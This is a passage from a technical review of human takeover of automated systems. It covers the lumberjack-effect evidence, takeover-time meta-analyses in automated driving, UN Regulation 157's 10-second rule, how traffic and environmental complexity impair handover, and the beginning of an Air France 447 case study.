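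| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the prediction, though more clearly for the benefits of automation in routine work than for its harm after a failure. Five of the nine experiments on failure found that more automation made things worse, and the other four found little effect or a slight improvement.

The harm looked much greater in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action, where the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. This finding has become a popular design rule that people who may have to take over should stay involved in choosing actions. However, only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The rule is plausible,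 and Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing would explain it, but the −0.90 estimate could easily change with more experiments.

#### The nuclear control-room experiment

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, questioned whether any of this applies to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. These results do not refute the prediction, but they leave it almost untested among professionals.

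Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, using a computer system that helped them carry out written procedures. The computer system had four settings, from manual to highly automated, and each crew used all four.

Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, and a fault in one of them left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure automation could not continue because the plant was not in the state required for the next step. The crew was supposed to notice the stuck valve and close a second valve to block it. A leak or electrical fault then brought the relief system into use, so the crew had to block the open valve quickly to avoid losing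 coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the same problem again. The solution was not obvious, and some crews never found it.

The crews responded to the fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness was higher. The study found no effect on workload.

#### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the failure of a valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as wrong advice. A support system that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness. The experimenters had asked operators after the scenario how important various plant readings had been and compared their answers with those of experts, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

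Wickens and colleagues also questioned the strength of the evidence. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real effect, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault. The operators had reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall*. They accepted that the original sample may have been small for some measures, so they added data from two more scenarios. In the larger dataset, degree of automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the chance of detecting an effect at 94%, though that figure depends on the size of the effect sought. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had itself included a wide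 range of indirect measures of awareness.

The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on an article by Skraaning and Jamieson about what counts as an automation failure. In hers, Endsley criticised the 2020 experiment, including its measure of awareness and its number of crews. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that no measure of awareness has been adequately validated for process control. They dismissed the operators' complaints, saying these might have come from unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. Shayne Loft, another commentator, thought the operators' opinions were important. He also suggested using Bayesian statistics, which can show how strongly data favour the absence of an effect.

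The objection about the valve seems the strongest, but it is weakened by the fact that the procedure automation did reach a limit. The automation could not continue, and the crew had to deal with a situation it was unable to handle. However, the crews did not face automation that carried on and got something wrong. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that highly trained crews can cope when a machine visibly stops, but it provides little evidence about silent failure. The missing measure of routine performance matters less, because the predicted harm after a failure can be tested without it.

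The experiment also does not show that experts never fall out of the loop. In slides on their simulator studies, Skraaning and Jamieson (2018) report that process experts who searched for such cases found 17 probable ones, and judged the crew to be in the loop in 127 others.

Expertise may also change the effect. Loft observed that laboratory participants usually meet failures at random, so they can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure. In aviation and defence, he had seen people learn which circumstances cause trouble and prepare to step in. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) asks whether the lumberjack effect will persist, grow or change among untrained people who use generative AI for almost any task.

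### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would use professional crews and measure their performance both while the automation works and after it fails. The automation should sometimes stop visibly and sometimes give wrong advice without warning, since the two failures may have different effects. Researchers would need to ask the crews about the plant's current state during the scenario. Both camps would also have to agree beforehand how small an effect counts as none.

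The surprise is the hardest part to arrange, because after one silent failure a crew will be looking for the next. Each crew can be surprised only once, so the researchers have to compare different crews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two degrees of automation (0.8 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level), they would need about 26 crews in each group, or 52 in all. For a medium difference (0.5 standard deviations), they would need 128 in all. If each reactor has six crews, that means every crew from nine reactors for the large difference and from 22 for the medium one. No single laboratory is likely to get that many, but nuclear operators already train regularly in simulators, so several plants could each add one unannounced automation failure to a session and pool the results.

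## How long a takeover takes and how well it is done

A driver who is out of the loop needs time to take over, and researchers have measured that time in well over a hundred experiments. Typically, people in a driving simulator play a game or watch a film while the car drives, and are then asked to take control. On average, they first act in less than 3 seconds, while the UN lane-keeping rules normally allow 10. But the first action comes early in a takeover, and an average shows little about the slowest drivers.

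### From the request to steady control

Suppose a driver is reading when the car asks her to take over because a vehicle has stopped in the lane ahead. She has to notice the request, look up, and put her hands and feet back on the controls. She also has to understand the scene, choose what to do, do it, and get the car driving steadily again. The times below are invented.

| Seconds after the request | What the driver does | What a researcher can record |
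|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Notices the request | Her eyes leave the book |
| 1.0 | Looks up | Her eyes settle on the road |
| 1.8 | Gets her hands and feet back | Her hand touches the wheel |
| 2.4 | Starts to steer left | The wheel turns by 2 degrees |
| 3.0 | Sees a car alongside and steers back | A glance at the mirror, a reversal of the wheel |
| 3.6 | Decides to slow down and move over behind it | No outward sign until she brakes |
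| 8.0 | Finishes changing lanes | The car crosses the lane line |
| 13.0 | Drives steadily | The car stops drifting from side to side |

The driver's takeover time is 2.4 seconds, but she had not seen the car alongside when she took over. Her first action was a mistake, but a researcher who recorded only takeover time would count it as a quick response.

The steps can overlap or change order, as they do here. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, group them into three stages: orienting to the situation, starting a manoeuvre and carrying it out. They reviewed 71 papers and found that researchers disagreed about when a takeover time ends. The most common end point was a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a brake pedal pressed a tenth of the way, but the steering threshold ranged from 0.25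 to 10 degrees. A driver may cross the lowest thresholds just by taking hold of the wheel. Thirty papers recorded when the driver switched the automation off, which may only require pressing a button.

How quickly drivers get their hands back on the wheel is also a poor guide to what they have understood. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite two experiments in which the time people took to get physically ready barely changed between scenarios. They suggest that this movement is closer to a reflex than to a considered response. Drivers may also fail to act even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, as the test-track crashes in the experiments by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues showed.

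### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It covers 129 experiments, almost all published from 2015 to 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. It includes only experiments in which people had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and responded to a single prompt, either a takeover request or an event on the road. It excludes experiments in which the hazard came into view before the request, because nobody could tell which of the two the driver had responded to.

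The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. This gives the best evidence of cause because the rest of the set-up stays the same. Second, they looked for correlations across all the experiments, which uses more data but can mislead when two factors vary together. For example, older participants tended to be tested in more realistic simulators, since universities often test students on simple ones. Third, they combined the two approaches in a statistical model that estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

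The table gives the average differences from the comparisons within experiments. Those marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer experiments.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device while the car drives | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and having no task | +1.19 s* |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
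| A request the driver can see coming | −0.54 s* |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* |

A driver who is holding a phone has to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. In another experiment, Zhang and other colleagues found that this movement took longer than perceiving the request to take over and understanding it.

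Practice may make these averages a poor guide to everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each person went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had done one a few minutes earlier. A driver who has to take over twice a year is more like a participant on the first attempt.

The model starts from a driver in an urgent situation who has been looking at a fixed screen, hears an audible request and does not have to allow for other traffic. It predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Its effects multiply. Holding the device raises the time by a factor of 1.26, to 2.71 seconds, and a situation with little urgency raises it by a factor of 1.59, to 3.43 seconds. Both together give

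2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 4.3 seconds.

The predicted takeover time is 1.62 seconds for drivers who were supposed to be supervising a Level 2 system. Having to allow for other road users slows takeovers.

Age made no clear difference, even though some of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by taking over promptly when they could have waited, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

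A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), sorted tasks by whether they occupied the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied both eyes and mind lengthened takeovers, and those that also occupied the hands lengthened them more. This broadly agrees with the earlier analysis, although Zhang and colleagues found that tapping or typing had no significant effect once they controlled for whether the driver was holding the device. If that is right, a phone mounted on the dashboard is safer than one held in the hand, and they recommend mounted displays for drivers who may have to take over urgently.

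### The slow drivers behind the average

Takeover times have a skewed distribution. Most people act within a few seconds, nobody can act in less than nothing, and a few take much longer than the rest. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. The share of takeovers that last longer than t seconds is then

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ s),

where m is the median, s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

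If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, then 6 seconds is ln(6 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and about 8% of takeovers take longer. Ten seconds is 2.41 standard deviations above it, and about 0.8% take longer. In a million takeover requests, about 8,000 drivers would still not have acted after 10 seconds, which the average of 3.4 seconds alone does not show.

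The average and standard deviation together still do not determine how many takeovers are very slow. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation (1.8 seconds) as the log-normal puts nearly the same share of takeovers above 6 seconds, but only about 1 in 7,500 above 10 seconds, compared with 1 in 125 for the log-normal. Both curves could fit most of the data, so an engineer who chose the wrong one could misjudge the share of takeovers above 10 seconds by a factor of 60.

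The assumed spread matters just as much. The table keeps the median at 3 seconds.

| Log standard deviation | Longer than 6 s | Longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 2.2% |

Liang and colleagues list averages and standard deviations for 28 conditions from three experiments. If the times were log-normal, their log standard deviations would lie between about 0.26 and 0.56, so 0.5 is plausible but near the top of that range.

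In the 2019 meta-analysis, conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82). A change that slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. If the median in the example rises from 3 to 4 seconds and the log standard deviation stays at 0.5, the average rises by 1.1 seconds, somewhat less than the average effect of holding a device. The share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds rises from 0.8% to 3.3%.

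Real drivers may be slower still, because a smooth curve fitted to alert volunteers does not account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that their results cannot show how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe in general.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

The shortest and longest takeover times in the literature are far apart. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took 19.8 seconds.

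The second group had no reason to rush. Zhang and colleagues borrow an explanation from Heikki Summala's work on braking, which distinguishes how fast people can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. A long takeover time may therefore reflect care, and it does not show that the driver needed that long. A short time does not show that the driver was ready either, since people who act within 2 seconds when the car gives them 5 may have acted too soon.

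Part of the pattern may also come from how researchers calculate averages. A short time budget cuts off the slowest responses, and people who never react are left out of the average. In the log-normal example, if an experiment ends after 5 seconds and the researchers drop everyone who has not yet acted, they lose 15% of the participants and the rest average 2.8 seconds. With a 10-second limit, they lose fewer than 1% and the average is 3.3 seconds. The longer budget appears to slow people by half a second, although nobody has behaved differently. That is well below the 1.35 seconds in the meta-analysis, so motivation probably still accounts for much of the effect.

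The effect of a longer time budget on takeover time also seems to level off. Liang and colleagues list an experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, in which average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. In two other experiments, takeover times were almost the same or slightly shorter when the budget was 3 seconds longer.

### Quick responses that make things worse

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover mainly from the movement of the car. A common measure is time to collision, the time until the car would hit an obstacle if neither changed speed:

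TTC = gap ÷ closing speed.

The minimum time to collision during the takeover shows how close the driver came to a crash. The hardest braking or cornering shows how violent the manoeuvre was and how close the tyres came to losing grip. The standard deviation of the car's position in its lane shows how steadily the driver steered afterwards. Of the papers Cao and colleagues reviewed, 19 reported this last measure, 17 reported the minimum time to collision, and only 7 counted collisions.

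Drivers who take over quickly may still do it badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered severely. In one of these, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds. Those with 5 seconds acted after 2.10 seconds on average and those with 7 after 2.89, so judging by takeover time alone would make the more dangerous condition look better. Roche and Brandenburg (2018), cited by Cao and colleagues, found that people pressed the brake harder when they had less time and when the request was more urgent.

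An invented case shows how a fast takeover can go wrong. A lorry has stopped 210 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, which gives a time budget of 7 seconds, and another car is following 30 metres behind. One driver brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds. A second driver, in the same position, looks in the mirror first, sees the car behind and brakes at 4 m/s². In both cases the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s².

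| Measure | Driver who brakes at once | Driver who looks first |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1.5 s | 3 s |
| Minimum time to collision with the lorry | 5.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Distance left in front of the lorry | 109 m | 7.5 m |
| Car behind | Hits the braking car | Stops 22 m away |

The first driver does better on takeover time and on minimum time to collision, but causes a crash. The second leaves little margin with the lorry, and with a 5-second budget would have had to brake harder. A single number can't describe either driver's performance. Liang and colleagues report that Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) raised a milder version of the same problem, noting that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly.

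The 2019 meta-analysis measured only time, so it cannot show which of its conditions produced good takeovers. This affects some of its practical conclusions. For example, takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make people take over faster, but they may have helped people steer the right way.

### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues use the term "takeover buffer" for the time a budget allows beyond the takeover time. They reviewed 100 articles and tabulated eleven experiments, whose researchers suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that reported takeover times, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, which add up to a budget of about 8.7 seconds. For a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², braking uses up 3.75 seconds of the buffer. This leaves 2.25 seconds for understanding the scene and for error.

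The 6-second buffer is less reliable than it appears, because in eight of the eleven experiments the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested. Comparing 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough. Gold and colleagues, for example, suggested at least 7 seconds but found that drivers who had 7 seconds were poorly aware of the situation. One experiment that favoured 15 seconds also raises the average, and without it the buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

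Liang and colleagues hypothesise that the outcome of a takeover improves as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, reaches a peak, and then gently declines. The improvement is well supported. The decline depends on what counts as a good outcome, because it comes mostly from inefficiency, discomfort and the risk that drivers will treat a very early request as a false alarm. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds over 15. Nobody has yet measured the shape of the curve.

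They also argue that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and set the time budget to match. A car with a camera could reasonably give more time to someone with a tablet in both hands than to someone gazing out of the window. But the prediction has to cover the slow end of that driver's range of takeover times.

### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157

The 10-second rule still applies. It is in the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of the amendments since then, includes no change to it. A further amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving. That regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object.

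Under Regulation 157, the car must make its takeover request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the car or the system fails severely, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting the usual 10 seconds.

Ten seconds is generous for a driver's first action. It is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, and in the log-normal example more than 99% of drivers act in time. If a driver does not, the car will usually slow down. Ten seconds is much less generous for getting fully back in control. Judging by the experiments, that takes 8.7 seconds on average, and the invented driver who was reading a book needed 13.

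The regulation sets a higher standard for the end of a takeover than most experiments do. Under the United Nations text, the driver must be holding the wheel, and must either override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, or be detected as attentive. The car may classify the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned towards the driving task. A 2-degree turn of the wheel is not enough by itself. The driver in the earlier table would have met the standard at 2.4 seconds, just before she saw the car alongside.

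To reduce distraction, another provision requires the car to switch off whatever the driver has been watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a request. This also makes the request harder to miss. The provision doesn't address a phone or a book in the driver's hands, although holding a device had one of the largest effects in the meta-analysis.

### Simulators, test tracks and roads

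Nearly all these numbers come from simulators. Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that the realism of the simulator had no significant effect on takeover time, but their most realistic category combined those five experiments with 40 that used simulators on moving platforms. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that takeover times in simulators match those on the road.

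Takeover times measured in a simulator may be too long or too short. Participants may feel less need to hurry because a crash can't hurt anyone. But they may also respond faster than drivers on the road, because they know the experiment is about automated driving and that something will probably happen within the hour. They are also unlikely to be tired from a night shift or to have been drinking.

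Takeovers appear to be faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis, and take this as a sign that simulators and real cars can give substantially different results. But the drivers probably differed too. Manufacturers' reports of this kind usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and intervene, and a professional with hands near the wheel should be faster than a volunteer using a tablet. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of the driver's job.

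Simulators are more reliable for comparisons than for absolute times. If holding a phone slows people in a simulator, it very likely slows them on the road too, even if the delay there is not 1.33 seconds. But a regulator choosing between 8, 10 and 12 seconds needs absolute times, especially for the slowest drivers.

Ordinary experiments are too small to measure how often drivers are very slow to take over. If 0.8% of drivers need more than 10 seconds, an experiment in which 50 people each take over once has a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Researchers would need 10,000 takeovers to observe about 80 that slow. Cars approved under Regulation 157 could provide that many, since each must carry a data recorder that records how the system and the driver interacted. Manufacturers could pool individual takeover times from these recorders, including the requests to which nobody responded.

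## Why complex environments make handover harder

Drivers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took over more slowly when they had to allow for other road users, yet the same time budget may have to cover both an empty motorway and a crowded one. Attributing the slower takeovers to complex surroundings explains little without an account of what complexity is and how it interferes with a handover.

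### What makes an environment complex

An environment is more complex when it contains more relevant objects, when those objects affect one another more, change faster and behave less predictably, and when more of the scene is hidden. Researchers can vary each feature separately.

| Feature | Simpler | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant objects | A stopped lorry on an empty road | The same lorry, with cars in both neighbouring lanes |
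| Interaction | Each car holds its lane and speed | One car brakes and the next swerves around it |
| Speed of change | Traffic closing at walking pace | Traffic closing at 30 m/s |
| Predictability | A ferry on its usual route | A kayak in the same channel |
| Hidden areas | An open road | A street lined with parked vans |

Only relevant objects make a handover harder, so a hundred parked cars behind a crash barrier make no difference to a driver changing lanes. But relevant objects also affect each other, and n of them form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so four road users form 6 pairs and eight form 28. The driver can ignore most of these pairs, but only after working out which ones matter.

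A single object can make an environment much more complex if it is hard to see and can go anywhere. Hoem and colleagues report that a hazard analysis for a self-driving passenger ferry in Norway singled out kayaks among the channel traffic because they are difficult to detect.

An environment can be difficult without being complex. An empty, icy road is hard to drive on, but there is little to work out. Weather can add both difficulty and complexity, since heavy rain lengthens a car's stopping distance and also hides other vehicles.

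### The argument in four premises

The case that complexity makes handover harder rests on four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Limits are harder to foresee in complex surroundings, so the warning comes later.
2. The operator needs longer to understand the scene.
3. Fewer actions are safe, and the right one is less obvious.
4. Machines tend to reach their limits where people also struggle, so operators inherit situations that are worse than average.

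A driver takes longer to regain control in a confusing scene, and a late warning leaves less time to do so. When few actions are safe, the driver may take longer to complete the manoeuvre, or may respond in time but do the wrong thing.

The claim about shared limits concerns how often these troubles arrive together. Suppose that 5% of driving takes place in hard conditions, and that the machine reaches its limits 20 times as often there as elsewhere. The share of handovers that happen in hard conditions is then

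(0.05 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 51%.

In a hypothetical example, drivers fail 10% of takeovers in hard conditions and 1% in easy ones, and hard conditions make up 5% of driving but 51% of handovers. A test that sampled ordinary driving at random would find a failure rate of about 1.5%, but the rate among real handovers would be 5.6%, nearly four times as high. A gap like this appears whenever the machine's limits cluster in conditions that are hard for people.

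### Hidden hazards, bends and rain

A car cannot warn its driver about something its sensors cannot yet detect. A pedestrian who steps out at 1.5 m/s from behind a van parked 1.5 metres from the car's path reaches that path in 1 second. On an open pavement, the car might have tracked the same person for far longer.

Road layout can hide a hazard too. On a bend of radius R, with a wall at distance w inside the car's path, the car can see along its lane for roughly

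√(8Rw).

With a radius of 750 metres and a wall 5 metres away, that comes to 173 metres. Suppose the same car can recognise a stopped vehicle at 300 metres on a straight road, travels at 30 m/s, and can brake at 4 m/s² in the dry but only 2 m/s² in the rain. The table shows how much time the driver has to take over before braking must begin.

| Road | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.3 s | 2.5 s |
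| Bend | 2.0 s | Already 1.7 s too late |

A quick driver could cope with the bend or the rain alone, but with both, even an instant response fails. An engineer who tested them separately would miss the problem. Slowing to 20 m/s beforehand would give the driver 3.7 seconds on the wet bend.

A machine may also fail to recognise that it is reaching its limit, even when nothing is hidden. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for finding such failures at the design stage. Their example is an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the unusual data bring the system close to the limit of its competence. Its advice may then change every few moments or take too long to understand. Larwood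 and colleagues suggest notifying the operator at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), but note that this edge could be difficult to detect.

This example is also relevant to how long an operator needs to understand the scene. The controller has to fit in an extra aircraft just when the adviser's output has become harder to follow. Larwood and colleagues offer it as an illustration, so it shows how the two problems could combine but not how often they do.

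People and machines usually drive more slowly in complicated places, so complexity does not always shorten the warning. A car travelling at 30 km/h in a crowded street that recognises a hazard 50 metres ahead has 6 seconds before reaching it. At 108 km/h on a motorway, with the hazard 150 metres ahead, it would have 5 seconds. Complexity is most likely to shorten the warning when the surroundings become complicated and the machine does not slow down.

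### What traffic does to a takeover

Experiments on traffic usually set the length of the warning in advance, so they can show what happens after the warning but not whether complexity shortens it.

In *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*, Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues tested 48 BMW employees in a driving simulator in 2014. The car was travelling at 120 km/h when two crashed cars suddenly appeared 233 metres ahead, 7 seconds away. Each driver met this hazard four times. Once, cars filled the lanes on both sides, so the driver could only brake at first. The other three times, the road was otherwise empty.

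A third of the participants drove manually throughout. The rest let the car drive and took over when it sounded a tone, which the manual drivers also heard. Before the tone, participants did either a memory task, which left their eyes free, or a visual search task on a screen. The table compares the two occasions on which the obstacle was in the middle lane.

| Before the tone | First action, empty road | First action, traffic on both sides | Crashes in traffic |
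|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually, memory task | 1.87 s | 2.32 s | 4 of 16 |
| Car driving, memory task | 2.41 s | 2.92 s | 3 of 16 |
| Car driving, visual task | 2.21 s | 2.71 s | 8 of 16 |

In traffic, 15 of the 48 drivers crashed. On the three occasions without traffic, there were 4 crashes in 144 encounters.

The time budget alone does not explain the difference. A driver who first acted after 2.92 seconds still had about 136 metres left, enough to stop the car with steady braking at 4.1 m/s². Drivers' peak braking in this scene averaged more than 8 m/s². Some may have touched the brake early but pressed it hard too late. Others may have steered into an occupied lane, since the count includes collisions with the cars alongside. Many drivers who had enough time did not use it well, which supports the claim about fewer safe actions.

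Traffic delayed the manual drivers' first action by about half a second, as it did for the people taking over, and 4 of the 16 manual drivers crashed. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the emergency itself. Of the 16 people who had been doing the visual task, 8 crashed, which suggests that traffic is especially dangerous for someone who has been looking away from the road. But with groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Radlmayr and colleagues found a significant difference only when they compared the visual-task group with both of the others.

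In 2016, researchers at the Technical University of Munich ran a follow-up with 72 drivers, again giving them a 7-second warning at 120 km/h. This time the next lane always had a gap they could move into. Each driver drove in three levels of traffic.

| Cars per kilometre in each neighbouring lane | Takeover time | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 s | 2.77 s |
| 10 | 3.42 s | 1.72 s |
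| 20 | 3.51 s | 1.59 s |

Traffic did not change how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, so they probably spent the extra second or so looking and deciding. This is good evidence that people need longer to understand a busier scene. The rest of the takeover was worse too, which suggests that drivers were not just starting later out of care. They cornered harder in the densest traffic than on the empty road, and they crashed more often whenever there was traffic, at a rate of roughly 10% or more.

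Doubling the traffic from 10 to 20 cars per kilometre made no significant difference to any of the measures. Perhaps a driver who wants to change lanes has to check only the nearest gap, so the cars further along don't matter. If so, the number of vehicles in view would be a poor measure of complexity.

Hesitation can also remove an option. Suppose the next car in the neighbouring lane is 25 metres behind and travelling at the same speed. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² for 3 seconds before deciding to change lanes, the other car will be only 7 metres behind and closing at 12 m/s. Changing lanes was reasonable at the start but is now dangerous. On an empty road, the driver could still have changed lanes safely after braking.

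Traffic had a larger effect in this experiment than the drivers' task, a guessing game meant to resemble a phone call. Gold, a co-author of Radlmayr's, modelled takeover performance and also found that task load had a rather small effect, and that drivers differed greatly. A car that monitors its driver but not the surrounding traffic may therefore misjudge how much time a takeover needs.

Both experiments used a blocked lane, which many automated cars could handle by braking. A car that slowed down as it issued the takeover request would give the driver more time. The results show what happens when a driver takes over in a hard situation at full speed, and they are a reason to avoid such handovers.

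### Do people and machines struggle in the same places?

Conditions such as fog and glare can hide the same information from both the person and the machine. In the poor-visibility incidents that NHTSA examined, Tesla's cameras often lost their view in conditions that would also have made it harder for the driver to see the road. A storm can bring many vehicles to their limits at once, so remote operators may have to deal with several of them at the same time.

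Other situations are hard only for the machine. An attentive driver could have seen the cones that Waymo's cars mishandled, or the stopped Honda that the Ford in San Antonio failed to detect.

The fourth premise therefore holds where the person and machine depend on the same evidence, or where the vehicle itself has become harder to control, but not where the machine has misread a scene that a person would understand at a glance. Handover is easier in that last case. It can still go wrong if the person is not looking, but the remedy is an earlier alert rather than exceptional skill.

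Developers could test the premise that cars request help in situations that are also harder for people by asking people to drive through those situations. If they did no worse than on ordinary stretches of the same roads, the premise would be false for that fleet. The result might also change as the machines improve. Once developers have fixed the mistakes that only a machine would make, a larger share of the remaining requests may come from conditions that are hard for both people and machines.

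### Alert operators and slow processes

A demanding scene might keep the operator alert, since a driver supervising a car through a busy city has more reason to watch than one on a deserted motorway. Gold and Bengler, in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, discuss evidence that people on the phone in an automated car braked sooner than those with nothing to do, and attribute this to greater mental activation. The Munich follow-up found no such benefit from its guessing game, but its drivers received a takeover request about every six minutes and had little time to become drowsy.

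Neither result shows that complicated surroundings have the same effect as conversation. Surroundings can only stimulate a driver who notices them, and a Level 3 driver may be reading. Extra stimulation can also interfere with a takeover. One participant in the follow-up missed a takeover request, apparently because the experimenter was answering a question in the guessing game just as the tone sounded. The experimenter had to step in after 5 seconds.

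The objection is stronger for people who are supposed to supervise continuously. The danger might be greatest for them when a quiet scene suddenly becomes complicated, because they lack the alertness that a busy scene brings and have no time to work out what is happening.

Time can also make complexity manageable. A ship's officer with twenty minutes before a crowded strait can identify the other vessels, ask for advice and slow down. But extra time does not guarantee understanding. Some of the nuclear crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment never found the fault. The time available may also depend on what the operator does first. An aircraft's crew at high altitude can have minutes to think, but only if they keep the aircraft stable.

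### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report in July 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, in a belt of tropical storms. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

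| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying took control and soon raised the nose |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display was correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning began |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea |

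#### How far the argument explains the accident

The crew had almost no warning, because the first speed reading began to fall no more than 1.5 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. They had expected turbulence and turned slightly to avoid it, but never mentioned the risk of losing their airspeed readings. Scientists knew little about the ice crystals in such clouds, which fits the claim that complex surroundings make a system's limits harder to foresee. But the industry already knew that the speed probes could ice up. Air France had begun fitting a different model, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

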